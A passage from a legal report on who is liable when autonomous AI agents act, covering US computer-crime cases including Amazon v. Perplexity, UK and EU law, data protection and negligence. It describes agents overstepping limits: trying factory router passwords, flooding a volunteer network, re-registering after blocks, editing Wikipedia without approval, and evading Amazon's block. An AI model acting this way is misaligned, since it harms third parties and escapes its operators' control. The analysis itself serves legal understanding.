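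The court added that neither breaking a website's terms nor getting round an IP address block is enough on its own. A blocked visitor may never notice the block, or may assume that somebody else on the same connection caused it.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate. His login was valid, but his department's policy forbade the search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorisation, because the database was open to him and the policy limited only his reasons for using it. The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given area. It did not decide whether a contract or policy can count as a gate, or only a technical barrier.

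The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that access to pages anyone can see without logging in is probably not "without authorisation", even after the owner objects. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, so it only had to judge how strong hiQ's case looked. hiQ eventually lost on LinkedIn's breach-of-contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment, according to Ropes & Gray.

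In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which means testing for or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Under the same policy, prosecutors should not treat an ordinary breach of a website's terms, such as using a false name on a social network, as a crime. An agent that looks for badly protected routers to warn their owners might qualify as a researcher. The research protection would not cover an agent that compiles a list of websites out of curiosity, although that agent may not need it. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop anyone from suing.

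### The injunction against Perplexity

Unlike these cases, *Amazon v. Perplexity* involves software that chooses its own steps. Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon through the user's own password-protected account.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. Its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Comet also did not send a label identifying itself as an agent. Such a label would have let Amazon block the agent without blocking the customer.

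Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. Relying on *Power Ventures*, she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation, because Amazon's customers could not give permission on Amazon's behalf. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

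### Why the appeals court lifted it

At the hearing in June, the judges asked who had "accessed" Amazon. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026 the court vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works:

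1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, which again contacts Amazon from the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicated with Amazon's. The judges also decided that Perplexity had not used the Assistant to gain access. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In their view, the user entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

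The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil cases too, because the Act uses the same words for civil and criminal liability. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

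The claim under California's law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes access, but the judges thought the user was the one who caused it. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might make shopping worse, but a customer who chose to use it would probably blame the Assistant.

### What the court left open

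The decision concerns one product and came at an early stage of the case. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved $5,000 of loss, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law on access after a refusal. The court also left open whether a company with more control over its agent could itself be the one accessing the computer, and whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

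On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful and potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September.

The case then continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon alleges that what Perplexity told the judges did not match its own servers, and is now relying more on contract law than on hacking law. If Amazon can show that the judges were misinformed about those servers, the ruling on access could lose its factual basis.

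### Does it matter where the agent runs?

When an agent runs on a machine its operator has rented, the company that runs the model only receives text and sends back the next step. Its servers need never contact the target, so its role is close to Perplexity's. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the operator is the one who accesses the target. The host is even less likely than the model company to be treated as accessing it, because the host supplies a machine and gives the agent no instructions.

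Other agents run on their developer's computers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. The developer's machine contacts the website directly, so a court might decide that the developer is accessing the site. Wilson Sonsini advise companies to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites their agents visit.

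Wu considers this a poor way to decide who is responsible, because the same user can give the same instruction and get the same result from either kind of agent. Wu would ask instead whom the agent was acting for. An agent that follows its user's directions would be presumed to have the user's authorisation, wherever it runs. The presumption would fail if the developer used the visit for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product.

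Wu's test suits a community better in one respect, because it does not depend on whether the operator or the developer controls the machine, which a maintainer cannot tell from a data-centre address in a log. But the maintainer cannot see the user's instruction either, so somebody would have to obtain the agent's records to apply the test. The test also does little to help a volunteer who objects to the task the user gave the agent.

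### Supporters and critics

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the decision as technically sound. The judges had relied on its brief for their account of Comet. EFF says the programmers it advises often worry about the Act, even those who only build tools that other people use to visit websites. McCarthy was pleased that the court had distinguished *Power Ventures*, though it did not overrule that case.

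Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's post, is less sure that the decision settles who acts online. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, which, as he understands it, supplied ticket brokers with buying software and relayed their requests through its own addresses. Under the new reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers instead. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much help a software company gives, and to treat the company as the actor once that help passes a threshold that is still unclear. That would make cases expensive to defend and their results hard to predict.

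He also asks what the ruling means for users. The judges wanted to protect users from criminal liability, yet named them as the ones accessing the site. Amazon's customers have a good defence because they were entering their own accounts, but the operator of an agent on a volunteer network may have neither an account there nor an invitation.

### Scanning an open network

Suppose Iris, the invented student, has joined DN42 and her agent begins to scan it. Probing a port to see whether it is open is probably not access under the federal Act, because nothing has entered the machine. *Moulton* supports this. California's law poses a greater risk to her, because its definition of access includes causing input to a computer's logical functions, and a probe arguably does that. She would still break that law only if she acted knowingly and without permission.

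The agent then opens the front page of each website it finds. This is access, but only to pages the owners have left open to every member. *hiQ* suggests this is lawful, although DN42 is less public than LinkedIn's profiles because visitors must join first. An owner who opted out beforehand would have a strong complaint under DN42's customs but a much weaker one under the Act, since LinkedIn's letter to hiQ made no difference.

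The legal position changes if the agent finds a router's login page and tries the factory password. A password is the clearest kind of gate, even if the owner was careless not to change it, and knowing a common password does not give anyone permission to use it. If the agent gets in and reads the settings, it has obtained information. To establish the basic offence, a prosecutor would then only need to prove Iris's intent.

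Overloading somebody's connection can be an offence even without access. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union had flooded a building company with calls and emails. A federal appeals court held that this could count as damage because the company could not use its systems normally. But the company also had to show that the union's conscious purpose was to cause damage. An agent that scans too fast usually isn't meant to cause damage. The two damage offences that don't require this purpose both require access, and a port scan probably isn't access. A scan that accidentally disables a volunteer's router may therefore break none of the four rules.

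DN42's members had explained on the pull request that the May agent's scan would overload their connections. If the agent's operator had read this and started the scan at full speed anyway, a prosecutor could have used the thread as evidence of intent, though wanting an index quickly is different from wanting to cut people off.

### Registering an account against the rules

An agent that edits Wikipedia without bot approval, as TomWikiAssist did, or opens its own GitHub account, which GitHub forbids, is probably not committing a federal computer offence. The sign-up pages are open to everyone, and the rules concern who may use them or how, much like the policy in *Van Buren*. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C. held that researchers would not break the Act by opening fictitious accounts on job sites, against the sites' terms, to study discrimination.

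The same goes for using a valid account in a way the terms forbid. The Ninth Circuit held in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) that downloading material by a prohibited method does not violate California's computer crime law if the person was entitled to the material. An agent that makes 40,000 requests a day where the terms allow 1,000 may owe its host community an apology, or damages for breach of contract, but it has not gained unauthorized access.

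Using a borrowed account is riskier. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, argues that a person using someone else's login has authorisation only while acting on the account holder's behalf, as an agent in the ordinary legal sense. He compares the login to a house key given to an employee to feed the pets. A stolen login gives no authorisation. On Kerr's test, if a Wikipedia editor lends a login to a friend's AI agent to fix the editor's broken links, the friend is authorised to have the agent fix those links, but not to have it use the login to write articles for the friend.

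### Asking a maintainer for access

The May agent's repeated requests were tiresome but not unlawful under the Act, because asking for something is not access, and the agent asked on a site where anyone could make requests.

The Act punishes attempts, but a prosecutor would need to prove that the operator intended to commit the offence and had taken a substantial step towards it. That case would be hard to make against someone who publishes the plan and asks for permission. Even renting five large machines in advance would not show an intention to use them without the maintainers' consent.

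A maintainer's permission does not authorise a login to another member's router. Similarly, in *Power Ventures*, permission from Facebook's users did not replace permission from Facebook.

The law is less clear when an agent lies to get access. Suppose the agent promises not to scan, joins DN42 and scans. The maintainers let it in, and it lied only about what it would do afterwards, so *Van Buren* suggests this is not an offence. Lying to get an administrator's password from a maintainer is legally riskier, because the agent has no right to enter the area the password protects and the operator may face fraud charges.

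### Returning under a new name after a block

Evading a block is the act most likely to cause an operator trouble, because it resembles what Power did after Facebook's letter. Suppose Wikipedia's administrators block an agent and write to its operator, who replies and then starts a second agent under another name. The operator knows of the refusal and has deliberately evaded it. The new username would not help, because *Power Ventures* concerned the company's permission to use the site, rather than the permission of a particular IP address.

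Even so, the case would be difficult for three reasons. Anyone can read Wikipedia without an account, so after *hiQ*, reading it despite a ban is probably not an offence. Editing is less clear because it changes what is on the server. But Wikipedia invites strangers to edit most pages, whereas Facebook's accounts were password-protected, so a court might treat the edits as only a breach of the site's rules. The Wikimedia Foundation would also need to show $5,000 in losses of its own to sue. A prosecutor would not need to show that loss, but is unlikely to take up a dispute about unwanted articles.

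Notice to the operator matters as much as the administrators' actions. An automatic block on an address is weak evidence that the operator knew access had been withdrawn, for the reasons the court gave in *Power Ventures*. A message naming the operator and saying that neither they nor any agent of theirs may return is much stronger evidence. A case against TomWikiAssist's operator would have been weak on this point, because nothing shows that the operator had read the block notice.

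Amazon's complaint also alleges a quick return after a block, but the Ninth Circuit did not reach that issue. Wu does not think such evasion makes access unauthorised, because Amazon's barrier targeted the customer's choice of software and the customer's password stayed valid. A blocked volunteer account is different because the community has refused the person or the account, leaving no valid login to rely on.

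### Proving intent when the operator did not foresee the act

The basic offence requires that someone "intentionally accesses" a computer, so carelessness and recklessness are not enough. A civil plaintiff has to prove the same intent, but to a lower standard of proof.

*Morris* doesn't solve the problem for agents. Morris was guilty even though his program got out of hand, but he had written the instructions that broke into other people's machines. He was surprised by how fast the worm spread and how much harm it did. When Iris asks for a list of websites and her agent logs in to a stranger's router, she is surprised by the access itself. She set the goal without mentioning passwords, and the agent chose how to pursue it.

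The agent's own intention does not fill the gap. Its log may contain a sentence such as "I will try the default password", which would be damaging evidence if a person had written it. If the agent is a tool, though, the sentence is evidence of what the tool did, not of what Iris wanted. Perplexity argued in its appeal that any intent to enter Amazon's protected pages belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted on the user's directions. That is convincing for a customer who asked it to buy something from Amazon, but it does not show that a user intends every step an agent invents. Wu also thinks that intent must rest on a human and would attribute it to the user who gave the agent its task, but a task as broad as "index the network" leaves the same doubt about each step.

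There may be nobody else to charge. The developer did not choose the target and may never have heard of DN42. Even though the agent intruded on the router, both the user and the developer can truthfully say that they did not intend the login.

A prosecutor would look for evidence that the operator knew more. The operator might have given the agent a password-guessing program, or told it to get into machines "by any means". Or the operator might have opened a daily summary that reported the agent's first login, then let the agent continue. Courts also treat a person as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. That rule could apply to an operator who turned off the agent's reports after a complaint, but probably not to one who never thought to read them.

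Unforeseen harm is no defence to the fourth offence once access is intentional. If Iris approves one login to a router that is not hers and the agent then wipes the router's settings, she, like Morris, cannot defend herself by saying she did not foresee the damage.

A clear warning to the operator is therefore more useful to volunteers than a long argument with the agent. Contract law may treat a message as received when it reaches the operator's system, but a prosecutor bringing a criminal charge needs evidence of what the operator knew. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should not bring a charge of access without authorisation unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The warning should identify the machine the agent entered, give the time of entry and state that the owner does not permit it. An operator who reads the warning and leaves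 the agent running can no longer claim that the next login was unexpected.

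## How do British and European laws treat the same conduct?

An operator whose agent disables a volunteer's router by scanning too fast has probably committed no federal offence in the United States. In Britain the same operator may have committed an offence, even without intending the disruption, because it can be enough that they knew the scan was unauthorised and recognised the risk but went ahead anyway. EU law requires member states to criminalise only intentional disruption, but allows them to criminalise more.

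### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence, under section 1, to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so Iris, the invented student, could not defend herself by saying that she had never heard of the router her agent entered. But she would be guilty only if she intended some access that she knew was unauthorised. If she asked only for a list of websites and the agent tried a factory password without being told to, the charge would probably fail, as it would in America.

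Under section 17 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is, even if they didn't have to get past a password. Access includes using a program or making a computer output data. A port scan is arguably access under this definition, because a probe to an open port makes the software behind it reply, but it probably isn't access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If a scan does count as access in Britain, the legality of an ordinary scan would depend on consent, which an owner can give implicitly.

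Section 3 deals with interference. It carries up to ten years in prison, and a prosecutor has to prove three things:

- The person did an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, or caused one.
- The person knew at the time that the act was unauthorised.
- The person intended to impair a computer or hinder access to its programs or data, or was reckless about doing so.

Temporary impairment counts. The wording about causing an act fits agents well because a court would not have to decide whether the operator or the agent sent the probes.

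### When implied consent runs out

The leading case on consent to receive network traffic is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon was 16 when an insurance company dismissed him. In January 2004 he downloaded the Avalanche program, set it to "mail until stopped" and used it to send emails to the company. By one estimate its servers received five million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager.

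Lennon's lawyer argued that a mail server exists to receive mail, so the company had consented to each email and therefore to all of them. The first judge agreed and dismissed the case, but the High Court reversed the decision.

Mr Justice Jack accepted that the owner of a mail server normally consents to receiving email, just as a householder consents to strangers walking up the path to the door but not to having the letter box choked with rubbish. He considered Lennon's conduct as a whole, so it didn't matter that the first few emails were harmless. He also suggested testing what Lennon knew by considering what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked the company for permission to start the program.

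Lennon later pleaded guilty, and the youth court gave him a two-month curfew with an electronic tag, according to The Register's *Teen hacked e-mail server* (2006).

The two High Court judges gave slightly different reasons, and the difference matters for agents. Mr Justice Jack relied on Lennon's purpose, which was to disrupt the company. An agent that builds an index has no such purpose. Lord Justice Keene relied on volume, reasoning that an owner does not consent to emails "in a quantity and at a speed which are likely to overwhelm the server", even if the server is open to everyone. His reasoning applies directly to a scan that is too fast for the machines receiving it.

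### A flooding scan that really happens

Suppose the May 2026 agent's operator lived in Manchester, and the agent had joined DN42 and started its hourly scan at full speed, saturating members' connections and causing several routers to stop responding.

DN42's members know that scans happen on their network, and many don't mind them. They have probably consented to a slow scan announced in advance, at least if they haven't opted out. On Keene's reasoning, they have not consented to the agent's scan. Jack's test of knowledge is also easy to apply, because the agent had asked and the members had explained in writing why they objected.

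Section 3 covers recklessness as well as intent to disrupt, so an operator could be guilty even if nobody wanted to cut anyone off. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, English courts have treated people as reckless if they were aware of a risk and it was unreasonable, in the circumstances they knew of, to take it. Under that test, an operator who never thought about other people's bandwidth is careless but not reckless.

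| What the operator knew | Likely position under section 3 |
|---|---|
| Had read the members' objections and let the scan start | Exposed: knew of the refusal and of the risk |
| Knew the speed, but honestly believed that members had agreed to the scan | Probably no offence, because recklessness about permission is not enough |
| Asked for an index and never learned of the scan | Probably no offence |
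| Learned of the scan from a complaint and left it running | Probably exposed for what happened afterwards |

The last row depends partly on *R v Miller* (1983), in which a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger by accident and then done nothing about it. Nobody has yet applied that reasoning to an agent, but an operator who ignores a complaint is in a similar position.

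Giving an agent enormous capacity and no speed limit is therefore useful evidence against an operator who understood what that capacity could do. It is weaker evidence against a beginner, or against someone whose agent ordered the machines itself. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by a security company's executive, suggests that the relevant question will be whether the outcome was reasonably preventable. That is close to the test for negligence in a civil claim, but section 3 requires more than negligence.

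Section 3ZA creates a more serious offence for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, including by disrupting "a system of communication". It too covers recklessness, and the usual maximum sentence is 14 years. Disabling a few routers on a hobby network would be unlikely to qualify, but disabling a community network that connects a whole valley to the internet might. Prosecutors seldom use the section. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that in July 2026 a court sentenced two young men to five and a half years each for the 2024 attack on Transport for London, in only the second case to end in a conviction under section 3ZA.

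### Britain still has no defence for researchers

The Computer Misuse Act has no defence for people who enter a system in good faith to find its weaknesses. Security companies have campaigned for one since 2020. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. In February 2026 MPs withdrew two proposed clauses on the Act from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill after ministers gave assurances. One of them, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), would only have required the government to review the need for a defence.

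The government then promised in the King's Speech of May 2026 to update the Act. It published no draft at that point, and The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that the changes might concern police powers more than researchers. By the summer the government had confirmed that reform should come through a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. The separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in mid-November.

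The best-developed proposal so far, Cybercrime Risk Orders, would restrict people rather than protect them. The orders would let the authorities impose conditions on someone they consider a continuing threat, even before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Poireault reports that the government plans to introduce them in late 2027 or early 2028.

### The EU minimum

Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, requires all EU member states except Denmark to criminalise several offences, including two that are relevant here. Illegal access means intentionally entering a system "without right" by infringing a security measure. Illegal system interference means seriously hindering or interrupting a system, intentionally and without right, for example by transmitting data to it.

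"Without right" means that neither the owner nor another rights holder has authorised the conduct and national law does not permit it. Countries need not punish minor cases, and the Directive's preamble gives insignificant damage or risk as an example. The preamble also states that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability, so an operator should not be criminally liable merely because its agent registered an account against a website's rules.

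A port scan by itself infringes no security measure, so it isn't illegal access. Logging in to a router with its factory password probably is an illegal access offence. A flooding scan could count as interference if it seriously hinders a system, but only if the operator intended it to.

National law defines intent, and the definition can be broader than an English reader would expect. In Germany, intent normally includes conditional intent, which means foreseeing that something may happen and accepting it. An operator who thought the agent might well break into a router, and accepted that, could therefore have intended the break-in. German law requires more for flooding. Disrupting a system by sending it data is computer sabotage only if the person intends to cause someone else a disadvantage and the disrupted data processing is of substantial importance to its owner. The data processing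 on a router kept for practice may not be that important.

### Where good-faith hacking is legal

The Directive does not require an exemption for independent security researchers. Some countries have created one anyway:

| Country | Position | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Exemption since 2023, now in its 2024 cybersecurity law | No intent to harm; no more intrusion than necessary; a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72; no publication without the authority's consent |
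| Portugal | Exemption added in December 2025 | The sole aim is to find and disclose vulnerabilities; immediate reporting; no denial-of-service attacks or stolen passwords; deletion of the data within ten days of the repair |
| Germany | No express exemption by August 2026 | Researchers depend on the owner's permission or on a narrow reading of the offence |

The German justice ministry published a draft exemption in early November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed days later and the draft never became law. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) argues for changing the law. It was written on behalf of Germany's informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, whose announcement, *Zeit zu handeln*, also calls for better treatment of researchers who do this work as volunteers.

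In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software. He had been investigating a fault for a client, and the password opened a database containing other customers' data. A German prosecutor could apply similar reasoning to a router's factory password, even though anyone can look it up.

### Could an exemption cover an unsupervised agent?

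Neither the Belgian nor the Portuguese exemption requires a human to carry out each step, so an operator could probably rely on one while using an agent as a tool. The conditions depend on what the operator set out to do. Someone who instructs an agent to find badly protected routers and warn their owners is pursuing the purpose these laws protect. If the operator wanted an index of websites and the agent happened to find a weak password, that discovery would not turn the work into security research.

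An agent would be good at meeting the deadlines. It could write the 24-hour report within a minute of finding a flaw and send it in the owner's language. It would have more difficulty keeping its actions proportionate. Checking that a factory password works may be necessary to confirm the flaw, but reading the router's settings and then trying the same password on neighbouring routers probably goes too far. A scan that overloads the network would also be hard to defend as proportionate. A person would have to decide where to stop, and an operator who leaves that decision to the agent risks it going further than the law allows.

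The safest arrangement is for the agent to look for signs of a weakness and ask the operator before it logs in anywhere. This loses much of the convenience of an unsupervised agent, but it gives the operator a record of what they approved, which would help to prove good faith.

### Data protection when an agent profiles volunteers

An agent can break the law without entering or overloading a computer system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, and a nickname or an IP address can be enough to identify someone. The UK has kept a similar law. When the DN42 agent's helper classified people in the chat by their behaviour, it was profiling them in the legal sense, even though the categories were silly.

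The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. This would probably cover notes that stay on a hobbyist's own computer, but it does not cover a public website, even one run as a private project. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up a page about her fellow volunteers, which said that one of them had injured her foot. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not protect her, because anyone on the internet could read the page.

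The duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. For a hobbyist's agent, the controller is probably the operator, who set the goal the notes were meant to serve, though an operator who never asked for profiles could dispute this. A controller needs a legal ground for using the data and has to tell the people it describes about that use. Those people can ask for a copy, object, and in many cases have the data deleted.

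Operators are more exposed under data protection law than under criminal law. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a data protection authority may fine a controller for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one. An operator who lets an agent publish web pages about named people without ever looking at the pages would find it hard to deny negligence. Complaining to the authority is free, which makes it more practical for a volunteer than suing over distress.

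Scan results can be personal data too. Amin and colleagues interviewed a researcher who pointed out that an internet address can lead to a network's administrator and a rough location. Another interviewee could tell from logs that a device was an internet telephone in a particular region. On DN42, where individuals own most of the networks, an index of machines is nearly an index of people. The researchers in the study removed or scrambled identifying details before sharing their data, and an agent could easily do the same if its operator told it to.

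### The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, people who deal directly with an AI system must be able to learn that it is one, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026). The same post notes that the UK has no specific regulatory system for AI.

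The duty binds the provider, which this report calls the developer. The developer must design the system to inform people that they are dealing with a program. The rule does not require the operator to disclose anything, so a maintainer who discovers after a week that "Sam" was a program may have a complaint against a software company previously unknown to them.

The Act distinguishes a model from a complete system, and the disclosure duty applies to the system, even if it is free and open-source. When a hobbyist connects one company's model to free software from somewhere else, it is unclear who the system's provider is. It might be the project behind the software, or perhaps the hobbyist who put the parts together.

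The EU AI Act also requires operators to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Unreviewed encyclopedia articles like TomWikiAssist's could fall under this rule. But the rule doesn't cover most hobbyists, because the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use the system for a personal, non-professional activity.

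Neither rule would have changed much in the spring of 2026. They did not yet apply, and the DN42 agent said in its first message that it was an AI. The duty to disclose an AI also does not require anyone to name its operator.

### Which country's law applies?

Several countries' laws can apply at once. Suppose Iris lives in Lisbon and rents a server in Germany, and her agent floods a router in Leeds with traffic. Portugal can prosecute her because she was there when she acted. England can too, because the Computer Misuse Act covers people abroad who act against computers in England. Germany's claim is weaker, since neither Iris nor the router was there. The Act also covers British citizens who act abroad, if their conduct is a crime where they act.

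The Directive similarly requires each member state to be able to prosecute if either the offender or the attacked system was on its territory. Belgium's exemption would therefore not protect a Belgian researcher from prosecution in Germany for entering a German router. On a network like DN42, an agent may reach machines in a dozen countries in its first minute, and its operator would have to comply with the strictest of those countries' laws.

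In practice, distance protects most operators from prosecution. The investigation into the Transport for London attack took nearly two years and involved the FBI, Europol and the Australian police, but that attack caused an estimated £29 million in damage. Police are unlikely to make the same effort over a €60 router.

Non-criminal questions fall under other rules. The GDPR can apply to an operator outside the EU who monitors the behaviour of people inside it. For claims over damage, courts in the EU and the UK normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, unless both sides live in the same country. If one scan breaks a router in Leeds and another in Lyon, the Leeds owner's claim against Iris would usually fall under English law and the Lyon owner's under French law.

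## Who can be made to pay for the harm an agent causes?

The operator is most likely to have to pay for harm an agent causes, but usually only if the operator was careless and the harm was foreseeable. In the EU, the developer may also have to pay under a new law on defective products that covers software released after 9 December 2026. Hosts will seldom have to pay. Many volunteers would recover little from anyone, because courts compensate people for broken property much more readily than for lost spare time or a slow connection.

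Volunteers usually have no contract with the operator, so most of their claims fall under tort, the law of civil wrongs. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers only unintended harm. Courts do not have to follow it, but few AI cases have reached them, and a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects the statement to be highly influential.

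### What negligence requires

A person who sues in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. The Taskforce saw no reason negligence claims could not work for AI. Slaughter and May note that if nobody was at fault, the loss normally stays with whoever suffered it.

Volunteers who sue in negligence may struggle to establish a duty of care. English law generally allows no negligence claim for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damaged property, unless the defendant had assumed responsibility towards the claimant. CMS's *UKJT consultation* describes this rule in the Taskforce's draft. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a power cable and stopped a factory. The owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not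 the profit on four more batches the factory could have melted during the power cut.

An agent that fills a volunteer's connection is in much the same position as those workmen. If the router works again once the probes stop, the volunteer has lost a day's use of it but has no damaged property to claim for. An operator who promised the members that the agent would stay below a certain speed might have assumed responsibility, but most operators make no such promise.

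The volunteer also has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose two agents each send 60 megabits per second down a 100-megabit line. Either agent alone would have left room for other traffic, so each operator caused the failure. If each agent sends 150 megabits, the line would have failed without either one of them, and both operators could deny causing it. The Taskforce thinks courts may then ask whether each defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

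The operator usually holds the evidence about the agent. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a court may draw conclusions in the claimant's favour if the defendant failed to keep relevant records, so an operator that deletes an agent's logs after a complaint risks weakening its own defence. Experts could rerun the agent with different safeguards, such as a speed limit, to see whether they would have prevented the harm.

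### The operator

The operator decided to run the agent, set its goal, and could have limited its speed or switched it off. The Taskforce thinks that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

A court could look at the norms for internet measurement to decide what a careful operator would have done. A&O Shearman expects judges to consult industry guidance when they assess how professionals use AI, and the same approach would make sense for scanning. DN42's rules of politeness are probably not a contract, but an operator who never announced a scan or offered an opt-out would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

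Some American courts use a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose Iris, the invented student, would need ten minutes to set a speed limit, and her time is worth £30 an hour. The burden is £5. If an unlimited scan has a 2 per cent chance of causing £700 of damage, the expected loss is £14, so she should have set the limit. Real figures are rarely this easy to estimate, but a speed limit costs so little that the exact amounts hardly matter.

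A court could hold a beginner who runs an agent to the standard of a competent operator. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, because the people she might injure needed the same protection whatever her experience.

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it took every care. This is called vicarious liability, and it requires another person to have done something wrong. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it, as Whittaker explains. If Iris runs a business and her employee floods a network at work, she may have to pay even though she supervised him well. If her AI agent floods the network instead, the claimant has to show that Iris herself was at fault.

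This gives careful operators of AI agents more protection than careful employers have. The extra protection makes little difference when the operator set no limits, but it matters more when the operator took sensible precautions and the agent bypassed them in a way nobody expected.

Foreseeability will therefore decide many cases. The Taskforce thinks developers and deployers are highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Because the test is about the kind of act, Iris need not have predicted the exact number of probes if she could have predicted that an agent building an index might overload somebody's equipment. It would be harder to blame her for the agent's decision to insult a maintainer on a blog.

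Who can be made to pay also changes as incidents become known. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that the draft statement considered AI that finds unexpected ways to reach a goal, and what a reasonable programmer could have predicted. Before the May 2026 case, a hobbyist could plausibly say that an agent asked for an index would not plan hourly scans of a whole network, but that claim is less plausible now.

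Suing a hobbyist may recover little money, because the operator may be a student with no savings. The developer and the host are usually companies that could easily pay the whole claim.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

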